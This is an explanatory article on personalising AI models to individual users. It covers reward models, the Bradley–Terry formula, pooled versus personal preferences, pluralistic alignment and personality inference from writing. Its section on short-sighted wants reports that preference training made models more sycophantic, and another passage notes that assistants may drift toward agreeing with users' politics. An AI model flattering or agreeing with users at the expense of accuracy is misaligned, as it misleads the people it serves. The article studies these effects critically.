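# Personalising AI models to individual users, and the risks of modelling people from their writing

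## What an AI model can learn about its user

Personalisation means changing an AI model's behaviour for one user, using information about that user. The models are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which learn to write replies by training on huge amounts of text. Developers normally train these models to suit people in general. Personalisation aims to fit both the content and the style of the answers to one individual, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research in the field. The system usually keeps a profile of the user, which may be a page of notes, a list of numbers or a small set of model weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

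A chatbot with no other access can learn about its user only from what they type. Personal agents, which carry out tasks in a person's own accounts, can draw on far more. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on September 8 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026), a figure that *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) attributed to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. OpenAI launched its rival agents, Dots, for Pro, Business and Enterprise customers on September 29 (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026) and opened them to its $20-a-month plan on December 2 (Forlini,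 *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Both products can reach emails, logins and calendar events, though the user decides what to connect (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "learn what matters to you".

### Preferences, personality and style

"What matters to you" could cover several kinds of knowledge. A preference concerns answers: which of two possible replies the person would rather have. Personality consists of lasting traits, which show up across many situations and over years. Style is the way the person writes, including sentence length, greetings, punctuation and pet phrases. Here is a short email from an invented manager called Maya:

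> Hi Tom, thanks for the draft. Could you cut it to one page by Thursday? I've checked the figures twice and the second table still doesn't add up. Sorry to be a pain! Best, Maya

A system could wrongly conclude from Maya's request for a single page that she prefers brevity, and start giving her short answers. The limit may come from a committee that refuses to read more than a page. Even if Maya does like brief reports, she may want a long, patient explanation when she asks a chatbot about a tax rule.

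Maya's personality is harder to infer, because a trait describes how someone behaves on many occasions and her message shows only one. Checking figures twice may suggest that she is conscientious, but she may do it because her job requires it or because last month's report contained a mistake. She could still be disorganised in the rest of her life. Apologising for asking may suggest that she is agreeable or anxious, but "Sorry to be a pain" is an ordinary courtesy in many offices. Any conclusion about her personality would be inferred data: information that a system has concluded and the person did not supply.

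Style takes the least guesswork, since the "Hi", the contractions and the exclamation mark are in the text. But it would be a mistake to generalise from them, because Maya is writing to a colleague she knows, and a letter to a regulator might contain none of them. She may not even have written the email herself. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reported that Gmail now drafts replies after analysing a user's past emails for style, greetings and sign-offs. By Google's internal figures, 70% of the business customers who used its drafting tool took the suggested text. If Maya did the same, a style profile (the part of a user profile that describes how the person writes) would describe the software as well as her.

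How a user writes is easy to confuse with what they like to read. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists tone, length, formality and structure among the things on which users' preferences differ, and people's own writing differs in all of these too. But a person who sends curt emails may like warm, full replies. Software should therefore copy a user's style when drafting their emails, but follow their reading preferences when answering their questions.

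### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and self-control. Extraversion is sociability and energy in company, agreeableness is warmth and willingness to cooperate, and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to feel low or irritable. Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. The Big Five grew out of studies in which people rated themselves and others on long lists of adjectives, and the ratings fell into about five clusters. Each trait is a scale on which most people score near the middle, so the Big Five does not sort people into types.

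The standard way to measure the traits is with a questionnaire. Respondents read short statements and mark how well each one fits them, often from 1 to 5. The International Personality Item Pool, a free collection started by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, includes two statements about extraversion, "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". The second is scored in reverse, so someone who marks 4 for the first and 2 for the second scores 4 on both, and averages 4. Questionnaires range in length from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which takes about a minute, to the 60-item BFI-2 and the 240-item NEO PI-R. The very short ones give noisier scores because each answer counts for more.

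Personality inference means estimating personality traits from a person's behaviour or writing rather than from a questionnaire. Researchers usually check the estimates against questionnaire scores and report the correlation, r, which measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Questionnaire scores also contain errors, because people may answer as they would like to be, and those who take the same test twice rarely get exactly the same scores. Statisticians describe this noise using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with its scores at only about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. So when an inferred score and a self-reported one disagree, the error may lie in the self-report.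 Researchers can also check inferred scores against ratings by friends or relatives.

Builders of personalised systems are interested in traits because they might help predict preferences that a user has never expressed. *PACIFIC* (2026) tests this idea. A language model had to answer questions in line with a user's preferences, given either no information about the user or five known preferences with no direct bearing on the question. When those five came from other areas of life but reflected the same Big Five trait as the question, accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5%. Adding preferences that reflected other traits lowered it again. However, the trait labels in this experiment were attached to preferences rather than to users. The result is good evidence that traits help in choosing which facts about a user to give a model, but it leaves open whether a system could predict what a user wants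 from their score on a personality questionnaire.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A system can also learn a person's preferences from their choices, without any theory of personality. In a preference comparison, developers show someone two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each out of ten, and it avoids the problem that people use the scale differently.

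A reward model turns many such choices into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r, which should be higher the more people are likely to prefer that answer. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B), which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. A score of 4 has no meaning on its own because only the difference matters, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

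Training infers the scores from the person's choices. For each comparison, the training program calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. A probability of 95% gives an error of about 0.05 and barely changes the model's weights, while a probability of 5% gives an error of about 3 and changes them much more. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has compared.

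The formula has no term for which user is choosing. Suppose that 70 users out of 100 always prefer the short answer to some prompt and 30 always prefer the long one. The best-fitting reward model scores the short answer about 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance that any given user will prefer it. That matches the group's overall split, but the true chance for each user is either 0% or 100%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticises pooled training mainly for losing this individual variation. A personalised reward model's scores depend on the user, and there are several methods for building one.

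The usual way to train a language model with these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages strange text that happens to score well. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

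The choice of β strongly affects how often the 30 users who like long answers get one. If the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained with a β of 1 gives the short one 70% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the odds in favour of the short answer rise to about 4,800 to 1, so a moderate majority among the people who made the comparisons leads the model to give every user the short answer almost always.

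Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* explains that DPO fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using an objective based on the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. The system generates several answers and sends the user the one with the highest score.

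### Where personal information enters a system

An AI model can learn about its user at several points, which differ in what they require and in how much of the process the user can see.

| Route | What it needs | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A user who can describe what they want | Everything, since the user wrote it |
| Stored memory | Earlier conversations, and a place to keep notes from them | The notes, if the product displays them |
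| Retrieved messages | Access to an inbox, chat log or files, and a search that finds the right passages | The permission, but often not which message affected an answer |
| User-specific reward model | Comparisons or other signs of what this user liked | The answers it favours, but not the scores |
| User-specific weights | The user's writing or choices, computing time for training, and storage | Only the change in behaviour |

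Instructions, memory and retrieved messages all work through the prompt. When Maya asks a question, the system adds her instructions, some saved notes and perhaps a few emails to it, and the model processes everything as one text. The model stays the same for all users. ChatGPT offers all of these options, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory and plugins as separate sources that a user can let a temporary chat use. Since August 20, one plugin has been able to read and search iMessage and SMS conversations on newer Macs, and since August 28, users have been able to connect several Gmail accounts at once. A Mac feature that is off by default records a user's activity in selected apps and websites. Gemini has a similar feature, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* tells users to turn it on in the settings and choose apps such as Gmail.

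Users can see when they grant access, but what happens afterwards is harder to follow. In May OpenAI added a control called "memory sources", which shows users some of the context behind a personalised answer, such as saved memories or past chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Because the list is incomplete, a user who gets an oddly curt answer may not find the note responsible for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that an answer based on retrieval can only be as good as the search. If the search turns up Maya's email to Tom when she is writing to a regulator, the model will have the wrong example to work from.

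User-specific weights change the model itself. Training a full copy for each person would cost far too much, but developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the system loads on top of the shared model for that user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that adapters make it practical to store and switch between versions for millions of users. It also argues that prompts can steer a model's surface behaviour but can't easily change how it reasons, and that a long history must be summarised to fit into a prompt, which loses detail.

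Other researchers criticise training as shallow. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) finds prompting and retrieval simple but inconsistent, with extra computation at every request. It considers trained models more robust, but adds that they too often copy a superficial style and miss what the user really wants. Both papers argue for new approaches, so they can be expected to judge existing ones somewhat harshly. It seems safer to accept the review's conclusion that no technique is best and that the choice depends on the data, the computing budget and the degree of personalisation required.

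*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. This combination may well work better than either method alone, but it would put the most lasting conclusions about a person where that person is least able to check them. A user can read a saved note that calls her impatient and object to it, but she can't read the same conclusion in an adapter's weights. Nobody else can easily read it for her either, unless the developer keeps a written record of what went into the training.

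## Deciding whether to personalise, and how far

Users can't easily check what a personalised model has learned about them, so a developer needs a good reason to train one. The main reason is that a single reward model serves people with minority tastes badly. Suppose 60 of 100 users like short answers, 40 like detailed ones, and everyone picks their favourite kind 90% of the time. The exceptions might come from tiredness or an unusually good answer of the other kind.

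If each user makes one comparison, the short answer wins about 58 times out of 100, with 54 wins from the users who like short answers and 4 from the others. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of ln(58/42), or about 0.32. As with the 70–30 split earlier, a language model that only maximises the reward will give everyone short answers, even though the lead is small. Short answers match what the 60 users would have picked 90% of the time and what the other 40 would have picked 10% of the time, an average of 58%.

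With a separate reward model for each group, short answers score ln(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than detailed ones for the 60 people who prefer them, and detailed answers score higher by the same amount for the other 40. Everyone then gets the kind of answer that they would pick 90% of the time.

The system must also work out which group a user belongs to. If it guesses from a single comparison, it is right 90% of the time, and the average rises from 58% to 82%. But for users who like short answers, the figure falls from 90% to 82%, because the system now misjudges some of them. More comparisons would reduce that loss. Real users are harder to sort, since their tastes, like Maya's, may depend on the question.

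### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed pooled training when there are more than two answers. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another in a comparison. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

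With two answers, the Borda count picks the majority's favourite, but a third answer can change the result. If we add a rambling answer to the example and ignore the occasional exceptions, the 60 users rank the answers short, detailed, rambling, while the 40 rank them detailed, rambling, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The detailed answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. The detailed answer now earns the highest reward, although 60% of users still prefer the short one. The answer a reward model favours therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

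The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions, whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Say that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but responses that mention it would lose four comparisons out of five.

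Pooled training ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. It can get the ranking wrong when one answer matters far more to some people than to others. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone felt. The paper notes that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since a system that catered to the most extreme users could be dangerous. People can also game a Borda count. The 40 users in the example might have ranked the rambling answer above the short one just to make the short one less likely to win.

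With a personalised reward model, the user's identity is no longer part of the hidden context, so the low-income student can hear about the grant. Developers can also look for hidden disagreement before they collect data about individuals. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they mixed comparisons that rewarded helpfulness with others that rewarded harmlessness, the share of variation in scores explained by the answers fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 when each kind was used separately.

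### How much people's preferences differ

To study real disagreements, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 the participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values and two were about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest. The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, to stop length from swaying the ratings, so PRISM contains little evidence about who likes detailed answers.

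Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for the importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54 and varied widely. Their rankings of the models also varied by location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. But people disagreed even when they had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists.

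In the US sample, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it competed with three others picked at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone, though some losses reflect variation in answer quality between prompts rather than differences in taste. They also simulated letting small groups choose a model for everybody. The US sample as a whole did better when 100 white participants chose than when 100 representative participants did, but the non-white participants did worse. As in the example of short and detailed answers, the average didn't show that some people were worse off.

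Tailoring a model to each country would not solve the problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all leaned towards secular and individualist answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out cases where participants preferred an ordinary model's answer to the specially written ones.

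Because the models give similar answers, developers can also learn less from users' comparisons. If four answers to a question about grief are all secular, a religious user cannot show that she would have liked a prayer. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

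### Whether individual rewards help in practice

Despite so much disagreement, direct tests of personalised rewards have mostly found small gains or none. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one that also learned from that person's own ratings. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but adding the individual's own ratings brought only a marginal further gain.

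One explanation is that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which questions. If people who ask about prayer tend to like religious answers, the model can give them without any information about who is asking. Some participants' tastes may also have changed in two years.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of unseen choices. Community Alignment contains deliberately varied answers, so a lack of variety can't easily explain the result there. A shortage of data can't easily explain it either, since the result held even for users with over 200 comparisons each. The method did work on artificial users with strongly conflicting tastes, where a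 shared reward predicted 52% of choices and personal rewards predicted 91%. So the real participants probably didn't disagree as sharply and consistently as the artificial users did. They may still have had weaker preferences, or preferences that the single underlying reward model represented badly.

Other evidence is more favourable to personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether general reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3. But trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no reward model could have matched them all. The paper suggests that the user who receives a personalised answer is the best judge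 of it.

It makes sense, then, to start with a good pooled model and add personal rewards only if they predict a user's unseen choices better than both the pooled reward and a reward fitted to another user. Eldagla and colleagues made the second comparison. If personal rewards fail either test, the developer has collected personal data without benefit.

### Personalisation within bounds

Even when personal rewards work, a user may like answers that harm other people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes limits at three levels. First, the law requires the company that provides the model to block illegal material, such as terrorist content and threats of violence, for everyone. Second, that company or one that builds a product on the model can add its own rules within the law, such as requiring the model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise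 cannabis. Third, users decide the rest, but they can't override the law or the companies' rules.

The case for giving users this freedom starts with ordinary models, which, as Kirk and colleagues point out, already reflect the tastes of the paid workers who compare answers during training. In one Anthropic project, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. A model without personalisation is therefore not neutral, and its users have had no say in whose preferences it reflects.

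The argument for limiting personalisation is that it can harm people other than the user. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), a later version of the argument, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues accept that a user may want a rebellious model but argue that a racist or extremist one would endanger other people and society. They compare this limit with John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others.

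The proposal handles extreme cases better than those in between. Companies would decide most of the disputed cases, partly on the basis of profit, and according to the 2024 paper they would probably decide differently. One might allow far-left or far-right models, and another only centrist ones. The legal level would enforce bad laws as well as good ones, so in a country that bans criticism of the government, models would have to refuse to write it. Rules about individual answers also can't easily catch a gradual slant, where every answer is lawful and reasonable but a user hears the same side of an argument for years.

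### Alternatives to a personal reward model

Developers can respond to disagreement without keeping a profile of anyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three approaches.

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. This approach suits a question like whether to legalise cannabis, where a user may benefit from arguments they hadn't considered. But it makes answers longer, and it creates false balance if a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one.

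Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the choice of judges shapes the result. Covering many views also does not guarantee neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. The approach has, however, become simpler to build. An earlier system combined a main model with several models of particular communities and another to summarise their output, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to present several views by itself.

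A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it leaves the answer an individual gets to chance. In the example, such a model would give short answers 58% of the time, whoever was asking. Compared with giving everyone short answers, users who like detail would get the kind they would have picked 44% of the time instead of 10%, but the others would drop from 90% to 56%, and the average would fall from 58% to 51%. The developer must also choose a population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a product with users all over the world.

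A steerable model adopts a perspective or style that someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts personalisation as a form of steering, but users can also steer a model themselves with an explicit instruction. A button marked "more detail" would serve the 40 users without a reward model or any stored data. Kirk and colleagues report that participants in *PRISM-X* viewed methods that ask for preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

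Instructions only work if people know what they want and can describe it. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities PRISM participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, although differences between the two tasks may explain some of this. A personal reward model may therefore help with preferences that users can't put into words. For length, tone and format, a developer should probably try visible controls first.

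### Divided worlds and short-sighted wants

A common objection to personalisation is that people's views of the world will diverge because each user will hear their own opinions repeated. Kirk and colleagues (2024) raise this risk, but they argue mainly by analogy with social media and had no measurements of personalised language models. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found, in an experiment with 1,000 participants, that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Matching an assistant's personality to the user's had little or no effect. A system that learns from ratings could therefore drift towards agreeing with its users' politics without anyone intending it.

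It is still uncertain whether this would change what people believe over months or years. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Participants' sense of closeness to the model and their view of its competence changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Because the study covered only five days of relationship advice, it can't show what years of political conversation would do.

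A single model for everyone can also spread the same slant to all its users, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that current models are slanted. The objection that personalisation could divide users into separate worlds is strongest when a model personalises its claims about the world or the arguments a user hears, and weak when users only choose how long their answers are.

Another objection is that people's choices don't always serve their interests. A student may prefer a tutor who gives her the answer, although she would learn more by working it out. The PRISM paper gives the example of participants who want human-like models despite evidence that these can cause harm. *PRISM-X* found that training on people's preferences increased sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Participants rewarded this behaviour in short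 conversations.

Pooled training has the same fault, since the model trained on everybody's ratings also became more sycophantic. This is a reason not to treat quick ratings as everything people want, with or without personalisation. Developers could ask users what they hope to achieve, or ask them a week later whether an answer helped. The student could tell her tutor in advance to hold back solutions, and the system should give that instruction more weight than her irritation during an exercise. It would be paternalistic to override a user's wishes for her own good without her agreement, and a company may judge her interests worse than she does.

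### What should vary

Length and tone are the easiest features to personalise, because a mistake does little harm and the user notices it at once. In user studies for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred answers with the amount of detail they wanted, and assistants that asked before acting. Adjusting difficulty needs more care. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tested an assistant that adapted to users' expertise. Users rated it as more helpful than an ordinary assistant but harder to understand, and non-experts thought the ordinary one suited their level better. A system that guesses someone's level should let them correct the guess.

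Moral and political framing is the hardest case. Someone planning a Catholic funeral reasonably wants advice that takes Catholic belief for granted, and would find a survey of other traditions tiresome. But if a model detects a user's politics and adjusts its account of a tax reform without telling her, she misses arguments she might have found convincing. A cautious compromise is for the model to adopt a moral or political perspective only when the user asks for it, to make clear that it is one perspective, and never to infer it from their writing. Some people will find even this too permissive, and others will object to having to declare their values before a model takes them into account.

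| Feature of the answer | Should it vary by user? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Follow the current request before past habits, and keep essential warnings in short answers |
| Tone | Yes | Change how warm or blunt the answer is, but not its verdict |
| Level | Yes | Show the assumed level and let the user change it |
| Examples | Yes | Draw on interests the user has mentioned, not on stereotypes about their background |
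| Facts | No | Select facts that are relevant to the user, but give everyone the same account of what is true |
| Safety limits | No | Let users ask for more caution than the minimum, never less |
| Moral framing | Disputed | Adopt a moral or religious perspective on request, and label it |
| Political framing | Disputed | Present several reasonable views by default, and don't infer the user's politics |

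## Training a reward model for an individual user

A shared reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, but one person may supply only a handful. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had fewer than four training examples for the average PRISM participant. Personalised reward models therefore have to combine a user's few choices with what the system has learned from everyone else, and they differ mainly in how they combine them.

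### Separate models and user vectors

The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. Other people's preferences don't affect the model, but it must learn both what makes an answer good and what this user likes, and a few dozen comparisons are rarely enough to learn both. If the answers the user chose happened to contain bullet points, the model may reward bullet points even if the user chose those answers for other reasons. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested this design by having reward models pick the best of several candidate texts. On product reviews, the models trained for individual users made worse choices than a single model trained on everybody's data. On another writing task, however, the shared model did no better than random selection.

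Alternatively, developers can train one model for all users, with a vector (a list of numbers) representing each user as an extra input. The reward is r(x, y, z_u), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and z_u is the vector for user u. Training starts with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them, along with the model's weights, to better predict users' choices. Users who make similar choices end up with similar vectors. If most people with vectors like Maya's prefer tables to long paragraphs, the model can predict that she will too, before she has compared the two.

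A new user has no vector, so the system has to create one. It can freeze the model and adjust only the vector until the scores match the user's choices, or use a second network to produce a vector from those choices. PAL, a 2024 design, makes the first method easier by learning a few prototypes of an ideal answer. It represents each user's ideal as a mixture of these prototypes and scores an answer by its distance from that ideal, so for a new user the system only has to find the right mixture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, argue that a single vector can lose the detail in someone's preferences, and that models trained on ordinary text may make poor use of a list of numbers.

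### Working out a user's type

A simple case shows how a few choices can reveal what a new user wants. Suppose again that 60% of users like short answers, 40% like detailed ones, and people choose the kind they like 90% of the time. A new user picks a detailed answer over a short one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the starting probability of each type by the chance that a user of that type would make this choice:

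- Detailed: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- Short: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The probability that this user likes detail is 0.36 divided by the total of 0.42, or about 86%. If the user picks a detailed answer again, the two products become 0.324 and 0.006, and the probability rises to about 98%. Some questions, such as a choice between a correct answer and a wrong one, would leave the probability unchanged because both types of user prefer the correct answer.

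The calculation assumes that everyone belongs to one of the two types. But a user might want short answers about work and detailed ones about her health. If her first two questions are about her health, the system assigns a 98% probability to her preferring detail and gives her long answers about work too. Each short answer she picks after that cancels out one detailed choice. After five of each, the probabilities are back at 60% and 40%. The calculation can't show that neither type fits her, because it doesn't include that option.

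Developers could add a "neither" option for users who fit neither known type and pick each kind of answer half the time. Suppose the system starts by giving this option a 5% probability. Ten evenly split choices are about 165 times more likely from such a user than from either known type, so the probability of "neither" rises to about 90%. This doesn't show what the user wants, but the system can fall back on the shared reward or ask her.

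A reward model's mistake about a user is harder to detect when the user's choices fit a known type for a different reason. Someone who likes worked examples may nearly always pick the more detailed answer because it usually contains one. The model then assigns a probability close to 1 to a preference for detail, and may favour long answers without examples. More comparisons of the same kind would only raise that probability.

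Papers often report results for "unseen users", who are usually new people with tastes similar to those in the training data. In tests with artificial users, the new users often belong to the same few types as the training users. Good results on them are weak evidence that a reward model will work for someone with unusual tastes.

### Weighted sums of shared features

Real tastes don't fall into two neat types, and a weighted sum allows for mixtures. Bose and colleagues borrowed the idea from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from the ratings of people with overlapping tastes. Their formula is

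r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a short list of scores that the model gives an answer on features shared by all users, and w_u is a list of weights for user u. The dot means that the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose one feature scores brevity and another scores thoroughness. A short answer scores 3 for brevity and 0 for thoroughness, and a detailed answer scores 0 and 2. For a user who weights both features at 0.5, the short answer has a reward of 1.5 and the detailed one has a reward of 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the short answer a 62% chance of being preferred. For a user who weights brevity at 0.2 and thoroughness at 0.8, the rewards are 0.6 and 1.6, and the detailed answer has a 73% chance of being preferred.

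In practice, training finds the features without anyone naming them. It starts from an existing reward model, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns how to combine these into a few features while also learning each training user's weights. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and finds the weights that best predict the person's choices. Because φ takes the prompt as well as the answer, a feature could even reward brevity for work questions and detail for health questions, if enough training users had that preference.

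The method fails for tastes that no mixture of the features can express. Bose and colleagues also require the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1, so the model can give zero weight, but not negative weight, to a feature that rewards something the user dislikes. Adapting to a user also doesn't always help. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models that blended several specialised parts became less accurate after adapting to simulated users from 50 examples each.

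### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a network to infer the user vector, so that a new user needs no fitting. Their method, VPL, has an encoder that turns comparisons into a vector and a decoder that uses the vector to score answers. With language models it works in four steps:

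1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The encoder processes the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison as a pair, then combines the pairs.
3. For each number in the user vector z, the encoder puts out a mean and a variance. The variance expresses how uncertain the estimate is.
4. The system draws a vector at random from this distribution and gives it to the decoder, along with the embedding of a new answer. The decoder puts out the reward.

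Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over users:

log P(the user's choice | z) − β × KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the user's choice well. In the second, q(z) is the encoder's distribution for this user and p(z) is a standard bell curve, the same for every user. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z) departs from p(z), and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the encoder could give each training user a vector far from all the others, and the decoder would have no basis for predicting the choices of a new user whose vector fell between theirs.

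Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards, which can differ greatly between users. In robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues addressed this by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to the alternatives. This is a Borda count for one user, and always lies between 0 and 1. In one simulation they also used the encoder's uncertainty to choose the most informative questions, and the robot performed as well with half as many questions.

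For the language tests, the researchers created artificial users who preferred either the more helpful or the more honest answer. On a dataset containing only the pairs of answers these users disagreed on, VPL correctly predicted 76% of choices, while a reward model shared by all users predicted 47%. VPL still did better than the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of a new user's choices, but not when they reversed half, because the choices then carried no information about what the user preferred.

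*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) later found that VPL can stop using the vector altogether. The decoder already sees the whole prompt and answer, so it can often predict choices fairly well without knowing the user. The encoder can then reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the same distribution for everybody, which leaves an ordinary shared reward. On a dataset with four artificial user types, VPL predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, and an ordinary shared reward predicted 57.4%.

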